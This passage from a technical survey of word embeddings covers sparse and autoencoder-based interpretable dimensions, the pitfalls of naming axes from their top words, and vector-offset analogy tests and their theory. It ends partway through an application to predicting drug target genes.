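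SPINE, from 2017, gets its codes from an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. It turns a GloVe or word2vec vector into 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1 and then back into the original vector. Its training penalises dimensions that are active for too many words, as well as values that are close to neither 0 nor 1. Word2Sense, from 2019, uses a topic model instead. Each dimension corresponds to a sense, and a word's value measures how relevant that sense is to it, so an ambiguous word can have several senses.

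Park and colleagues measured what sparsity costs by comparing skip-gram vectors with sparse versions made from them:

| | Skip-gram | Sparse | Sparse, no negative numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 300 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Word similarity | 0.374 | 0.390 | 0.384 |
| Analogies about meaning | 66.8% | 64.0% | 56.6% |
| Grammatical analogies | 65.2% | 59.4% | 48.0% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 74.1% | 75.1% | 76.1% |
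| Type of question | 92.0% | 91.0% | 91.8% |

Sparse, non-negative codes do almost as well on the classification tasks but score 17 points lower on grammatical analogies. BiImp's strongest setting shows a similar pattern. The drop is probably because the penalty sets small values to zero, and the difference between *walk* and *walked* may depend on those values.

In the same study, the sparse vectors scored 1.09 on the distance ratio and the original vectors scored 1.26. The ratio is unreliable for comparing embeddings with different distances, so the lower score doesn't prove that the sparse vectors are harder to interpret.

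### Sparse autoencoders on text embeddings

Researchers now apply much the same method to the inner layers of language models and to embeddings of whole texts. A sparse autoencoder computes a code *z* from a vector *x*, keeps only the positive values or only the few largest, and reconstructs the vector as *Dz*. The entries of *z* are called features, and they often outnumber the dimensions of *x* many times over. A person or a language model then reads the texts that activate each feature most and gives the feature a name.

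Accuracy falls because the reconstruction misses part of the original vector. If it misses 10% of the vector's squared length, the cosine between the original and the reconstruction can be as low as 0.95. This may not matter for sorting texts into broad subjects, but in a search the right document often scores less than 0.05 above the next one. A search engine can avoid the loss by ranking documents with the original vectors and using the features only to explain the ranking, although the explanation will still leave out the missing 10%.

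Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, worked with models that embed a sentence by averaging the vectors of its tokens (words or pieces of words). They learned a dictionary for the tokens, and trained the codes to predict each token's part of speech and grammatical role as well as to reconstruct its vector. The sentence needs no dictionary of its own, because averaging the tokens' codes gives the code of the averaged reconstruction:

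$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}Dz_t=D\bar z$$

One can therefore trace a feature of the sentence back to the words that contributed it. In the average, though, a feature that is weakly present in every word looks the same as one that is strongly present in a single word.

Even when a feature activates for only a few words, those words may be unrelated. In *Learning Coherent Representations*, Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues (2026) address this with a different penalty. For each feature, they average the word vectors, weighting each word by its squared activation. The penalty grows with the distance of the active words from this average, so a feature can be active for many words as long as they lie close together. Similar penalty terms make the features that are active for one word resemble each other and ensure that every word has a suitable feature.

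They trained small BERT models with 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 2,000 words, and showed the ten strongest words of each feature to Claude Opus 4.7, which judged whether all ten belonged to one category. With the penalty, an average of 87.6 of the 256 features passed, including years, kinship terms and hedging adverbs. When they trained without the penalty but still allowed no negative numbers, no features passed in any of five runs, so Claude evidently didn't find a category in every list. The loss of accuracy was negligible, but this is little evidence of how much accuracy a large model would lose.

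### Dimensions from similarities alone

Another way to avoid arbitrary coordinates is to ignore them and start from the similarities between items. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, take a table *S* of similarities and look for a table *W* without negative numbers such that

$$S\approx WW^{\mathsf T}$$

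As in non-negative skip-gram, banning negative numbers limits the ways *W* can be rotated. The number of dimensions is chosen by hiding some of the similarities and seeing how many dimensions predict them best.

They applied this to human similarity ratings, brain recordings, an image model and word associations, repeating each analysis from 30 random starts. The reliability of the dimensions was above 0.82 in every dataset. That figure includes a standard correction, and without it the value would be about 0.69. This is good evidence that the dimensions recur, although they aren't identical each time.

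People produced the word associations by naming three words in response to each of 8,647 cues. The resulting dimensions covered themes such as food, alcoholic drinks, physical strength and affection. Together they predicted ratings given by other people, with correlations from 0.59 for how familiar a word is to 0.84 for how pleasant it is. Because the predictions used all the dimensions at once, they show that the table contains the right information, but don't test whether any one dimension is named correctly.

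Mahner and colleagues also warn about using too many dimensions, because the extra ones can fit noise and still appear to have a theme. Even when a dimension's top words look convincing, researchers still need to check that the dimension recurs.

### Axes without a good name

Researchers still use ICA on current text-embedding models. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues applied it to 25 of them, including models from Google and OpenAI, in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026). They used datasets of paired texts, such as a sentence and its translation, or a document and its summary. For each model and dataset, they fitted 32 axes to all the texts and measured how far the two texts in each pair differed on each axis.

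For translations, the better models tended to concentrate the difference on a few axes. Across the models, the rank correlation between this concentration and the score for matching English sentences with their Finnish translations was 0.945. To check whether the main axis was stable, Myntti and colleagues refitted ICA eight times for four of the models. The axis reappeared reliably for all ten language pairs in two models, for nine in another and for seven in the last. For Ukrainian in one model, six runs produced the same main axis and the other two both produced a different one.

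To name the main axis, the researchers then embedded the 10,000 most common words of a language and listed those that scored highest and lowest on it. This gave no clear categories for the summaries or for a dataset of contradictory statements. Those datasets have only 80 and 90 pairs, which is very few for fitting 32 axes. There may also be no word for what the axis represents. A document and its summary share a subject but differ in length and detail, and few single words suggest "more detailed".

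### How the top words can mislead

An axis can be mislabelled even when its highest-scoring words seem clear. One model has an axis that seems to represent whether a text is in English or Finnish, but its three highest words happen to be *quotations*, *quotes* and *quote*, so anyone who named it after them would call it "quotations". The next words, *maybe*, *perhaps*, *memories*, *somehow* and *remember*, don't fit that name, and the words at the other end are Finnish, including *suomennos* (a translation into Finnish) and *käytätkö* (do you use).

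Li and colleagues describe each axis by the three words that score highest on it, and one of their groups of axes shows a milder version of the problem. They label the group "fishery". This fits the Japanese words, which mean *fishing industry*, *fisherman* and *whaling*, and the Chinese words, which mean *fisherman*, *sampan* and *whaling*, but the English words are *boat*, *sail* and *buoy*. Someone who saw only the English words would have called that axis "sailing", and the three axes may share only a connection to the sea.

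Top words can also suggest a topic when the feature is about grammar. One feature that Tehenan and colleagues found has the top words *they*, *him*, *wife* and *husband*, which suggest a theme of people or family. Its most common grammatical role is the subject of a sentence, with 61% of cases. Neither label is quite right, since *him* is not normally a subject and the other 39% of cases have different roles.

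In each of these cases, reading more words would have exposed the problem. A person naming an axis should read the words at both ends and some from further down the ranking, and for text embeddings, whole texts too. It helps to set aside half of these words before choosing the name, then have someone who knows only the name predict which of the set-aside words score high. Someone given only the name "quotations" would have no reason to expect *maybe* near the top or a Finnish verb at the bottom.

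## Solving analogies by adding and subtracting vectors

The difference *woman* minus *man* defines an axis on which every word has a score. One can also add this difference, called an offset, to another word's vector and find the word closest to the result. Adding it to *king* should lead to *queen*. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed in 2013 that adding offsets solves many analogy questions, and these questions soon became a standard test of word embeddings.

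### The procedure

To answer "man is to king as woman is to what?", a program does the following:

1. It scales all word vectors to length 1.
2. It computes *king* − *man* + *woman*.
3. It computes the cosine similarity between the result and every word in the vocabulary.
4. It drops *man*, *king* and *woman* from the list and returns the remaining word with the highest cosine.

To answer "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to what?", the sum is *b* − *a* + *c*. Swapping *b* and *c* doesn't change the sum, so "man is to king as woman is to what?" and "man is to woman as king is to what?" have the same answer. Both of those questions make sense, but Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) point out in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* that the swapped question doesn't always. Adding *remarry* − *marry* to *write* is a reasonable way to look for *rewrite*. Adding *write* − *marry*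 to *remarry* is the same calculation, but no one would understand the question "marry is to write as remarry is to what?"

The usual test is the Google analogy set, which has 19,544 questions in 14 categories, such as capitals, plurals and past tenses. The program has to pick the one expected word from the whole vocabulary, so guessing scores practically zero. The categories differ greatly in size, and two categories of capital cities make up 26% of the questions. Capitals are easy, so they raise the overall score. In *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) found that GloVe answered 79.6% of all the questions correctly, but only 67.8% when each category counted equally.

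### A sum of three similarities

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that the arithmetic amounts to comparing words in pairs. If all word vectors have length 1, the dot product of two words is their cosine. For a candidate answer *x*,

$$\cos(x,\,b-a+c)=\frac{x\cdot b-x\cdot a+x\cdot c}{\|b-a+c\|}=\frac{\cos(x,b)-\cos(x,a)+\cos(x,c)}{\|b-a+c\|}$$

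The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The program searches for a word that is similar to *king* and *woman* but not to *man*.

One large similarity can outweigh the other two. Levy and Goldberg's example is "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?". They compared word2vec with older vectors made directly from co-occurrence counts. These are the cosines for the count vectors:

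| Cosine with | *Iraq* | *Mosul* |
|---|---|---|
| *England* (added) | 0.049 | 0.031 |
| *Baghdad* (added) | 0.206 | 0.244 |
| *London* (subtracted) | 0.038 | 0.031 |
| Total | 0.217 | 0.244 |

*Iraq* is more similar to *England*, since both are countries, but this advantage is tiny compared with the similarity between the two Iraqi cities. The program therefore answers *Mosul*. Levy and Goldberg suggested multiplying and dividing instead:

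$$\frac{\cos(x,b)\,\cos(x,c)}{\cos(x,a)+0.001}$$

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. *Iraq* now scores higher, 0.259 to 0.236, because it is 1.6 times as similar to *England* as the other candidate is, and that ratio affects the score however small the two cosines are.

On the Google set, the new formula raised accuracy from 45.1% to 68.2% for count vectors but only from 62.7% to 66.7% for word2vec. The gain for word2vec was probably smaller because of how the formula handles negative cosines. Cosines between word2vec vectors can be negative, so Levy and Goldberg first convert each cosine *t* to (*t* + 1)/2, which never is. The logarithm of 1 + *t* is close to *t* when *t* is small, so after this conversion the product ranks words much as the sum did. In their own example, the word2vec cosines with *England*, *London* and *Baghdad* are 0.130, 0.141 and 0.755 for *Mosul*, and 0.153, 0.130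 and 0.631 for *Iraq*. They report that *Iraq* scores higher, by 0.736 to 0.691, but they calculated those scores from the unconverted cosines. With the conversion, *Mosul* scores higher, by 0.868 to 0.831.

With the multiplicative formula, count vectors did about as well as word2vec. Levy and Goldberg conclude that neural training preserves patterns already in the counts rather than creating the analogies.

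### Why programs leave out the input words

Without the fourth step of the procedure, the program usually returns one of the words in the question. These invented vectors, all of length 1, show why: *king* = (0.96, 0.28), *queen* = (0.8, 0.6), *man* = (0.28, 0.96) and *woman* = (0, 1). The offset *woman* − *man* is (−0.28, 0.04), which is short. The table gives the cosines after adding this offset to *king* and after subtracting it.

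| | *king* | *queen* | *man* | *woman* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *king* + (*woman* − *man*) = (0.68, 0.32) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| *king* − (*woman* − *man*) = (1.24, 0.24) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.19 |

In the first row, the nearest word is *king* itself. Once the program drops the input words, it returns *queen*, which counts as a success. But it also returns *queen* in the second row, where the offset points in the wrong direction. The first answer is therefore correct because *queen* is the nearest neighbour of *king*, not because of the offset.

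The formula with three cosines shows how good an offset must be for *queen* to beat *king*. For vectors of length 1, the condition is

$$(\textit{queen}-\textit{king})\cdot(\textit{woman}-\textit{man})>\tfrac12\,\|\textit{queen}-\textit{king}\|^2$$

The step has to go more than halfway from *king* to *queen*, but in the example it goes 45% of the way. If the two offsets are equally long, this requires the cosine between them to exceed 0.5. Real offsets often have a lower cosine. For example, Grand and colleagues' results imply a cosine of only about 0.35 between two difference vectors for the same property.

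Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested the effect of allowing the input words as answers, using word2vec vectors on the Google set. The program returned the third word of the question in 93% of cases and the second in 5%, so it got at most 2% right, compared with 60% when it excluded the input words (averaged over categories). Rogers and colleagues found the same pattern with GloVe on a harder test, where the third word was the most likely result and the correct answer was no more likely than the first word.

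The size of the drop depends on the vectors and the formula. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, used word2vec vectors that Google had trained on news. Allowing the input words as answers lowered accuracy from 74% to 21% with the standard formula, and from 75% to 47% with the multiplicative one.

A person would not answer "king" either, so leaving out the input words is a sensible way to get better answers. It becomes a problem when someone takes the resulting accuracy as evidence that the embedding represents a relation by a constant offset. Linzen proposed comparing the method with others that ignore or reverse the offset. For plurals, returning the nearest neighbour of the third word was right 70% of the time, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it was right 45% of the time. A high score on plurals therefore mostly means that words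 like *banana* and *bananas* are close together.

These comparisons can reverse the ranking of embeddings. Linzen trained three that differed in how many words on each side counted as neighbours:

| Neighbouring words on each side | Offset | Nearest neighbour only | Gain from the offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 11% | 42 points |
| 5 | 60% | 24% | 36 points |
| 10 | 58% | 25% | 33 points |

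The first embedding has the lowest accuracy but gives the best evidence of consistent offsets.

Linzen also reversed the questions. If adding a constant offset leads from cities to states, subtracting it should lead back equally well. But accuracy fell by 11 points on average, and from 69% to 17% for American cities and their states. Part of that drop occurs because a state has many cities and only one counts as correct. For well-known capitals, where each country has one, accuracy still fell from 90% to 53%. The changes in accuracy correlated strongly with those of the nearest-neighbour method (r = 0.72), which doesn't use the offset.

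### Analogies as evidence of bias

Leaving out the input words also produced some of the most famous claims about stereotypes in embeddings. The title of *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) is itself one of these analogies. Nissim and colleagues asked several such questions again and let the program return any word:

| Question | Input words left out | Input words allowed |
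|---|---|---|
| *man* is to *doctor* as *woman* is to | *gynecologist* | *doctor* |
| *he* is to *doctor* as *she* is to | *nurse* | *doctor* |
| *man* is to *computer programmer* as *woman* is to | *homemaker* | *computer programmer* |

The unbiased answer to the first question is presumably *doctor*, but the standard program removes that word before choosing an answer. Someone who reports *nurse* as evidence of bias is therefore reporting the best of the remaining answers.

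Nissim and colleagues call the answers in the last column arguably less biased, but these answers are weak evidence that the embedding is fair. A program that is allowed to return its input words does so for most questions, even when the embedding clearly distinguishes men from women. It would therefore probably answer *doctor* even if the embedding were quite biased.

The 2016 paper also used a formula that takes only two words, such as *she* and *he*, and finds pairs of words whose difference points in nearly the same direction as the difference between those two. The words in each pair must be at most 1.0 apart, and both must be among the 50,000 most frequent. When Nissim and colleagues used this formula to find the counterpart of *doctor*, these settings gave *midwife*. A maximum distance of 0.9 gave *nurse*, 0.8 gave *doctors* and 1.2 gave *woman*. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words,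 the answer was *gynecologist* at all these distances. The original vocabulary excluded that word because it ranks 51,839th in frequency.

The answer *gynecologist* to "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" also shows that the question is ambiguous. A gynecologist is a doctor whose patients are women, but the person asking may have meant a doctor who is a woman, and the input doesn't specify which. With the same vectors, "man is to doctor as dog is to what?" gives *veterinarian*, which is plainly about patients.

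People also choose which questions to ask and which answers to report. In the questionnaire for the 2016 paper, online workers had to mark analogies as stereotypes, and the instructions gave *doctor* and *nurse* as an example of one. A 2019 paper by Thomas Manzini and colleagues reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". They had accidentally asked the reverse question, so they had actually found "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They corrected this in later versions, but when Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce the examples in the last version, one reported word came 7,172nd on average in the program's ranking.

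Nissim and colleagues say explicitly that embeddings are still biased, but there are more direct ways to measure this bias. Dufter and Schütze compared each occupation's similarity to *man* and to *woman*. *Homemaker* had a cosine of 0.40 with *woman* and 0.22 with *man*, while *hitman* had 0.27 with *woman* and 0.41 with *man*. This comparison excludes no answers and allows a neutral result.

### Learning a relation from many pairs

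A single pair of words is a poor sample of a relation. *Queen* is also the name of a band, so the difference between *king* and *queen* contains some rock music. Rogers and colleagues show how much the choice of pair matters for verbs with the prefix *re-*. They asked for the counterpart of *marry*, which should be *remarry*, using ten different example pairs:

| Example pairs | Answer |
|---|---|
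| *acquire*–*reacquire* | *fiancée* |
| *tell*–*retell* | *betrothed* |
| *engage*–*reengage* | *eloped* |
| *appear*–*reappear*, *establish*–*reestablish*, *invest*–*reinvest* | *marries* |
| *adjust*–*readjust*, *arrange*–*rearrange*, *discover*–*rediscover* | *marrying* |
| *apply*–*reapply* | *remarry* |

The distance between *marry* and *remarry* is the same in all ten questions, so it can't explain why only one example pair works. The offsets of the example pairs must differ.

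Drozd and colleagues tried two ways of using many word pairs at once. The simpler one averages the pairs' offsets and adds the result to the new word's vector. An average offset can also represent relations outside ordinary language, such as the one between a drug and the genes it acts on.

Their other method, LRCos, does without offsets. It treats "what is to France as Tokyo is to Japan?" as a request for a word that belongs with *Tokyo*, *Beijing* and other capitals, and is close to *France*. Logistic regression learns to recognise the group. It gets the known capitals as positive examples, and the countries and some random words as negative ones. The score of a candidate *x* is

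$$P(x\text{ is a capital})\times\cos(x,\textit{France})$$

Rogers and colleagues found that LRCos works equally well whether or not the input words are allowed as answers. This makes sense because *France* has a cosine of 1 with itself but a low probability of being a capital.

The logistic regression in LRCos learns one direction, an axis like those in the previous sections. Dufter and Schütze replaced it with an axis from their own method, DensRay, and multiplied each word's position on that axis by the cosine. On fastText vectors, average accuracy over four types of relation was 60% with DensRay and 61% with LRCos. On Google's news vectors, it was 48% with DensRay and 45% with LRCos. The success of these methods is evidence that a relation's target words share a direction, but not that every pair has the same offset.

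### Which relations work

The Google set contains mostly easy relations. The Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS) has 50 word pairs for each of 40 relations, ten of each of four types:

- inflections, such as *student*–*students* and *follow*–*followed*
- derivations, such as *able*–*unable* and *bake*–*baker*
- encyclopedic facts, such as *Athens*–*Greece* and *blood*–*red*
- word-meaning relations, such as *sofa*–*couch*, *up*–*down* and *peach*–*fruit*.

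The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The first six rows are from Drozd and colleagues, and the last two are from Dufter and Schütze.

| Vectors and method | Inflections | Derivations | Encyclopedic facts | Word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, offset from one pair | 61.0 | 11.2 | 26.5 | 9.1 |
| word2vec, average offset | 69.8 | 15.2 | 34.6 | 9.6 |
| word2vec, LRCos | 87.2 | 45.6 | 43.6 | 15.4 |
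| GloVe, offset from one pair | 59.9 | 10.2 | 31.5 | 10.9 |
| GloVe, average offset | 68.8 | 11.2 | 44.8 | 13.0 |
| GloVe, LRCos | 74.6 | 17.0 | 40.6 | 16.8 |
| word2vec (Google's news vectors), LRCos | 88 | 44 | 34 | 18 |
| fastText, LRCos | 97 | 80 | 45 | 26 |

With the standard offset method, GloVe vectors gave the right answer to 79.6% of the Google analogy questions but, on average, only 28.1% of those in BATS. The LRCos method does much better than the offset method on derivations in word2vec, so the information was in the vectors but the offset method couldn't retrieve it. An analogy score therefore depends on the method as well as the embedding.

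Spelling helps explain the 80% for derivations in fastText. fastText builds a word's vector from its fragments, so all words ending in *-ness* share part of their vectors, and a classifier can recognise the group partly by that ending. The two words in a pair share fragments too, which brings them closer together. Their average cosine is 0.63 in fastText, compared with 0.44 in the news vectors. The high score is useful for finding derived words, but it is weaker evidence of how well the embedding represents meaning.

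Word-meaning relations remain hard with every method. Distance is part of the reason, since Rogers and colleagues found that all the methods do worse when the answer is far from the starting word. But distance can't be the only reason, because in fastText, pairs with a word-meaning relation are almost as close as derivations (0.62 compared with 0.63). Accuracy is still only 26% for word-meaning relations, compared with 80% for derivations. The answers also don't form a recognisable group the way words ending in *-ness* do. *Couch*, *automobile* and *faithful* share only the fact that each is a synonym of some other word.

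In a few categories, excluding the input words from the possible answers lowers the score. For the question "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", the right answer is *white*, which the program can't return because it is an input word. Rogers and colleagues found that this exclusion lowers accuracy when the second word of the question is extremely similar to the answer.

### Ratios of co-occurrence

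word2vec never sees an analogy during training, so it needs explaining that offsets work at all. Pennington and colleagues suggested in their GloVe paper that relations correspond to ratios of probabilities. Suppose *she* is ten times as likely to occur near *queen* as near *king*. It should then also be about ten times as likely near *woman* as near *man*. The analogy holds if the ratios agree in this way for every context word *c*:

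$$\frac{p(c\mid \textit{king})}{p(c\mid \textit{queen})}\approx\frac{p(c\mid \textit{man})}{p(c\mid \textit{woman})}$$

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, proved this for an ideal version of word2vec. The proof starts from the earlier result that the dot product of a word vector and a context vector equals their pointwise mutual information minus log *k*. Subtracting one word from another cancels log *k* and the frequency of the context word, which leaves

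$$c\cdot(\textit{king}-\textit{queen})=\log\frac{p(c\mid \textit{king})}{p(c\mid \textit{queen})}$$

If the ratios are equal, *king* − *queen* and *man* − *woman* have the same dot product with every context vector. If the context vectors span the whole space, the two offsets must be identical. Conversely, identical offsets imply equal ratios.

This assumes that the vectors reproduce the co-occurrence table exactly, which a few hundred dimensions can't do. It also doesn't explain why the ratios should agree.

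Ethayarajh and colleagues derived a second condition that one can check on a corpus without looking at every context word. For each pair, it uses the quantity

$$\text{csPMI}(x,y)=\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}+\log p(x,y)$$

If an analogy holds exactly, csPMI must be the same for all its pairs, such as *Paris*–*France* and *Berlin*–*Germany*. The proof assumes, among other things, that word vectors and context vectors are identical apart from scale, and that every word is equally likely to occur near another copy of itself. The theorem also implies that the squared distance between two words falls linearly as csPMI rises. In Wikipedia, the correlation had a magnitude of about 0.5, while the theory predicts 1.

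Ethayarajh and colleagues mainly tested whether analogies work better in categories where csPMI varies less between pairs. They found a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and the variation in csPMI across the 14 Google categories. But the categories also differ in how often the paired words occur together. Capitals of well-known countries had a median of 3,436.5 co-occurrences and 95.4% accuracy, while currencies had a median of 19 and 9.2% accuracy. Calculated from the published table, the rank correlation between accuracy and this frequency is 0.71, as strong as the rank correlation between accuracy and the variation in csPMI. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect frequency to matter, because embeddings fit frequent pairs more closely. But the test can't show that csPMI explains any differences in accuracy beyond those explained by frequency.

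Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, start from paraphrases. *King* paraphrases *man* and *royal* if the words that occur around *king* are distributed like the words around *man* and *royal* when these two occur together. In the same sense, an analogy requires *queen* and *man* together to paraphrase *king* and *woman* together. They prove that

$$\textit{queen}=\textit{king}-\textit{man}+\textit{woman}+\text{error}$$

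and split the error into parts. One part measures how far the two pairs are from being paraphrases. The others measure how strongly *king* depends on *woman* and *queen* on *man*, in the corpus as a whole and near each context word. These dependence terms appear with opposite signs and can cancel if the two pairs are similar in this respect.

Apart from the compression into fewer dimensions, the equation follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds for any four words, even unrelated ones such as *queen*, *bicycle*, *soup* and *Tuesday*. The claim that the error is small for analogies needs evidence. Allen and Hospedales show this for *king* and *queen* in one small corpus, where *queen* had a smaller error than the other words. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that Allen and Hospedales give no systematic evidence beyond this example. Allen and Hospedales in turn find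 the csPMI condition poorly motivated and say that some of its assumptions fail.

### Words as lists of attributes

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason for the equal ratios. It models a word as a list of yes/no attributes, such as royal and female. Each attribute affects how often two words occur together, independently of the other attributes.

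Suppose two words that agree on royalty occur together 1.6 times as often as chance, and two that disagree 0.4 times as often. For gender, let the factors be 1.2 and 0.8. *King* and *queen* agree on royalty but not on gender, so they occur together 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 times as often as chance. For *king* and *woman*, the figure is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Taking logarithms turns these products into sums, with a separate term for each attribute. Apart from a constant, the following vectors reproduce the whole table exactly:

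| | Royalty | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| *king* | 0.83 | −0.45 |
| *queen* | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| *man* | −0.83 | −0.45 |
| *woman* | −0.83 | 0.45 |

Now *king* − *man* + *woman* is exactly *queen*, and the program would find it without excluding any words from the search. Each attribute has its own axis, although rotating the vectors could hide this. Attributes that affect co-occurrence less have shorter offsets.

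The model explains several earlier observations, including that analogies work better in embeddings built from the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratios than from the ratios themselves. Without the logarithm, the effects multiply, and the table contains extra patterns for combinations such as "royal and female". If two attributes have strengths of 0.8 and 0.7, their combination has a strength of 0.56, so an embedding with few dimensions will represent it before a third attribute with a strength of 0.1. Combinations also make the arithmetic fail. On an axis where *queen* and *man* are 1 and *king* and *woman* are −1, *king* − *man* + *woman* is −3 instead of 1, the value for *queen*.

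Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues found in 2020 that analogies can still be solved after removing from the corpus every direct co-occurrence of the pairs in question, such as *king* with *queen* and *man* with *woman*. A model with eight attributes has 256 words, and each word has only one partner that differs from it in gender alone, so removing these pairs changes one of the 256 entries in each row of the table. When Korchinski and colleagues made the corresponding change to co-occurrence counts from Wikipedia, accuracy hardly fell.

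Analogies can work in the model even when many combinations of attributes don't exist as words. In a version with twelve attributes, Korchinski and colleagues deleted 85% of the 4,096 possible words and added random noise, and the analogies still worked very well.

Dhruva Karkada and colleagues found earlier in 2025 that the strongest directions in the co-occurrence table already separate kinds of meaning, and that accuracy rises as an embedding keeps more of these directions. The attribute model also explains this, because further dimensions add nothing useful once there is one for every attribute. An older theory by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues assumes instead that word vectors spread equally in all directions. All the directions would then be equally strong, but in Wikipedia they clearly are not.

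These results support the model, but Korchinski and colleagues built it to explain most of them, so they are weaker evidence than successful new predictions would be. Their accuracy formula, as printed, also allows the input words as possible answers. This doesn't matter in the model, where the sum exactly equals the answer's vector, but it could make a large difference for Wikipedia. Korchinski and colleagues don't say whether their program excluded the input words.

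The model may explain why BATS scores differ so much between types of relation. An offset is constant only if the relation changes the same attribute in every pair. This is roughly true of gender and plurals. Among opposites, *hot* and *cold* differ in temperature, while *rich* and *poor* differ in wealth. Synonyms ideally don't differ in any attribute. The model therefore predicts that offsets will fail for both relations.

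However, it can't explain the failures with *re-*, since repetition looks like a good example of a single attribute. Real attributes probably don't act independently. For example, *remarrying* and *reinvesting* appear near different words. Korchinski and colleagues also mention hierarchical attributes and words with several senses as limits of their model.

Researchers had largely stopped using analogies to evaluate contextual embeddings by 2019, but theoretical work has since extended to language models. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses a simplified next-word prediction model and describes concepts as principal components of the statistics of the model's training text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) and *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) also trace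 the geometry inside language models to text statistics.

### Analogies that people make

The psychologists David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson proposed a parallelogram model of analogy in 1973, before word embeddings existed, to describe how people reason. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) tested the model with word2vec and GloVe against a large collection of human judgments about how similar two relations are. The model matched these judgments better for some kinds of relation than for others.

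The geometry of offsets also limits how well they can match human judgments of relations. Comparing the offsets of two relations gives the same similarity whichever relation comes first. And if one offset is close to a second, and the second is close to a third, the first and third can't be very far apart. Human judgments don't have to follow such rules. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky showed that people may agree more readily that *a* is like *b* than that *b* is like *a*. Chen and colleagues found evidence that judgments about relations break such rules too, a problem that better training of the vectors could not remove.

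People also see some pairs of words as better examples of a relation than others. One test, from a 2012 competition called SemEval, covers 79 relations. It provides a few typical examples of each, such as *king*–*crown* and *police*–*badge*, and the task is to judge how well other pairs, such as *wife*–*ring*, fit the same relation. With word2vec vectors, Levy and Goldberg scored 38.5% using the standard formula and 44.8% using one that compares only the directions of the two offsets. On the Google set, however, comparing directions scored 14.5%, while the standard formula scored 62.7%. When every word in the vocabulary is a candidate, moving from *king* in the direction of *woman* − *man* can lead to almost any female word, royal or not. In the SemEval test, the people who compiled the pairs had already chosen related words, so what was left to judge was mainly direction.

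Many analogies also have more than one good answer. Rogers and colleagues give the example "trout is to river as lion is to what?" *Den* is a reasonable answer for someone who thinks of the river as the trout's home, and *savanna* for someone who thinks of habitats. *Zoo* and *circus* are possible too. The SAT, an American college entrance exam, avoided this difficulty by offering a list of answers. It dropped its analogy questions in 2005 after critics called them ambiguous puzzles. BATS accepts several answers to some questions, but nobody can list every answer a person would find reasonable.

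## Predicting the genes a drug acts on by vector arithmetic

Most drugs work by binding to a protein, and biologists usually identify the protein by the gene that encodes it. Databases list thousands of drugs with their target genes. In *Predicting drug–gene relations via analogy tasks with word embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) treated these pairs as analogies. If the same offset leads from many drugs to their targets, adding it to another drug's vector should lead to that drug's target too. Researchers could then use the method to decide which genes to test first.

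### The abstracts and the vectors

Ordinary word embeddings handle biological names poorly because a gene such as HER2 can have ten or more synonyms, while a name such as *AP2* can mean a gene, a chemical or a cell line. In *BioConceptVec*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2020) therefore used PubTator, a program that replaces each mention of a gene, mutation, disease, chemical, cell line or species with a standard identifier, on about 30 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. They then trained word2vec, GloVe and fastText on the processed abstracts to produce vectors for more than 400,000 concepts.

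Yamagiwa and colleagues tested BioConceptVec's skip-gram vectors and also trained their own on about 35 million abstracts dating up to 2023. The figures below are for their own vectors, which did about as well as BioConceptVec's or better. The vocabulary has 28,284 drugs and 51,057 genes. The 5,968 known drug-gene pairs come mainly from KEGG, a database of genes, drugs and biological processes, and link 1,980 of the drugs to 634 of the genes.

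The method can't predict the genes for a drug that has no vector, and in these embeddings a name needs at least 30 mentions to get one. Coverage was also a problem for *Predicting drug characteristics using biomedical text embedding*, which could directly match only about 70% of its drugs to BioConceptVec concepts.

### One offset from thousands of pairs

Yamagiwa and colleagues average the offsets of all the known pairs:

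1. For each known pair, they subtract the drug's vector from the gene's vector.
2. They average the 5,968 differences. The result is the relation vector.
3. They add the relation vector to the vector of the drug in question.
4. They subtract the average gene vector from this sum and from every gene's vector, and rank all 51,057 genes by cosine similarity to the sum.

The first gene on the list was a target of the drug in 30.0% of cases, and at least one of the first ten was a target in 68.6%. The list contains only genes, so the program can't return the drug it started from, as it often would in an ordinary analogy.

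Part of this success may come from closeness alone, as it did with plurals. Yamagiwa and colleagues don't report what happens if one takes the gene nearest the drug. But they do report something very similar, which becomes clear from rearranging the sum. Let *d* be the drug's vector, *v* the relation vector and *ḡ* the average of all genes. Let *d̄ₚ* and *ḡₚ* be the average drug and the average gene in the known pairs. Since *v* equals *ḡₚ* − *d̄ₚ*,

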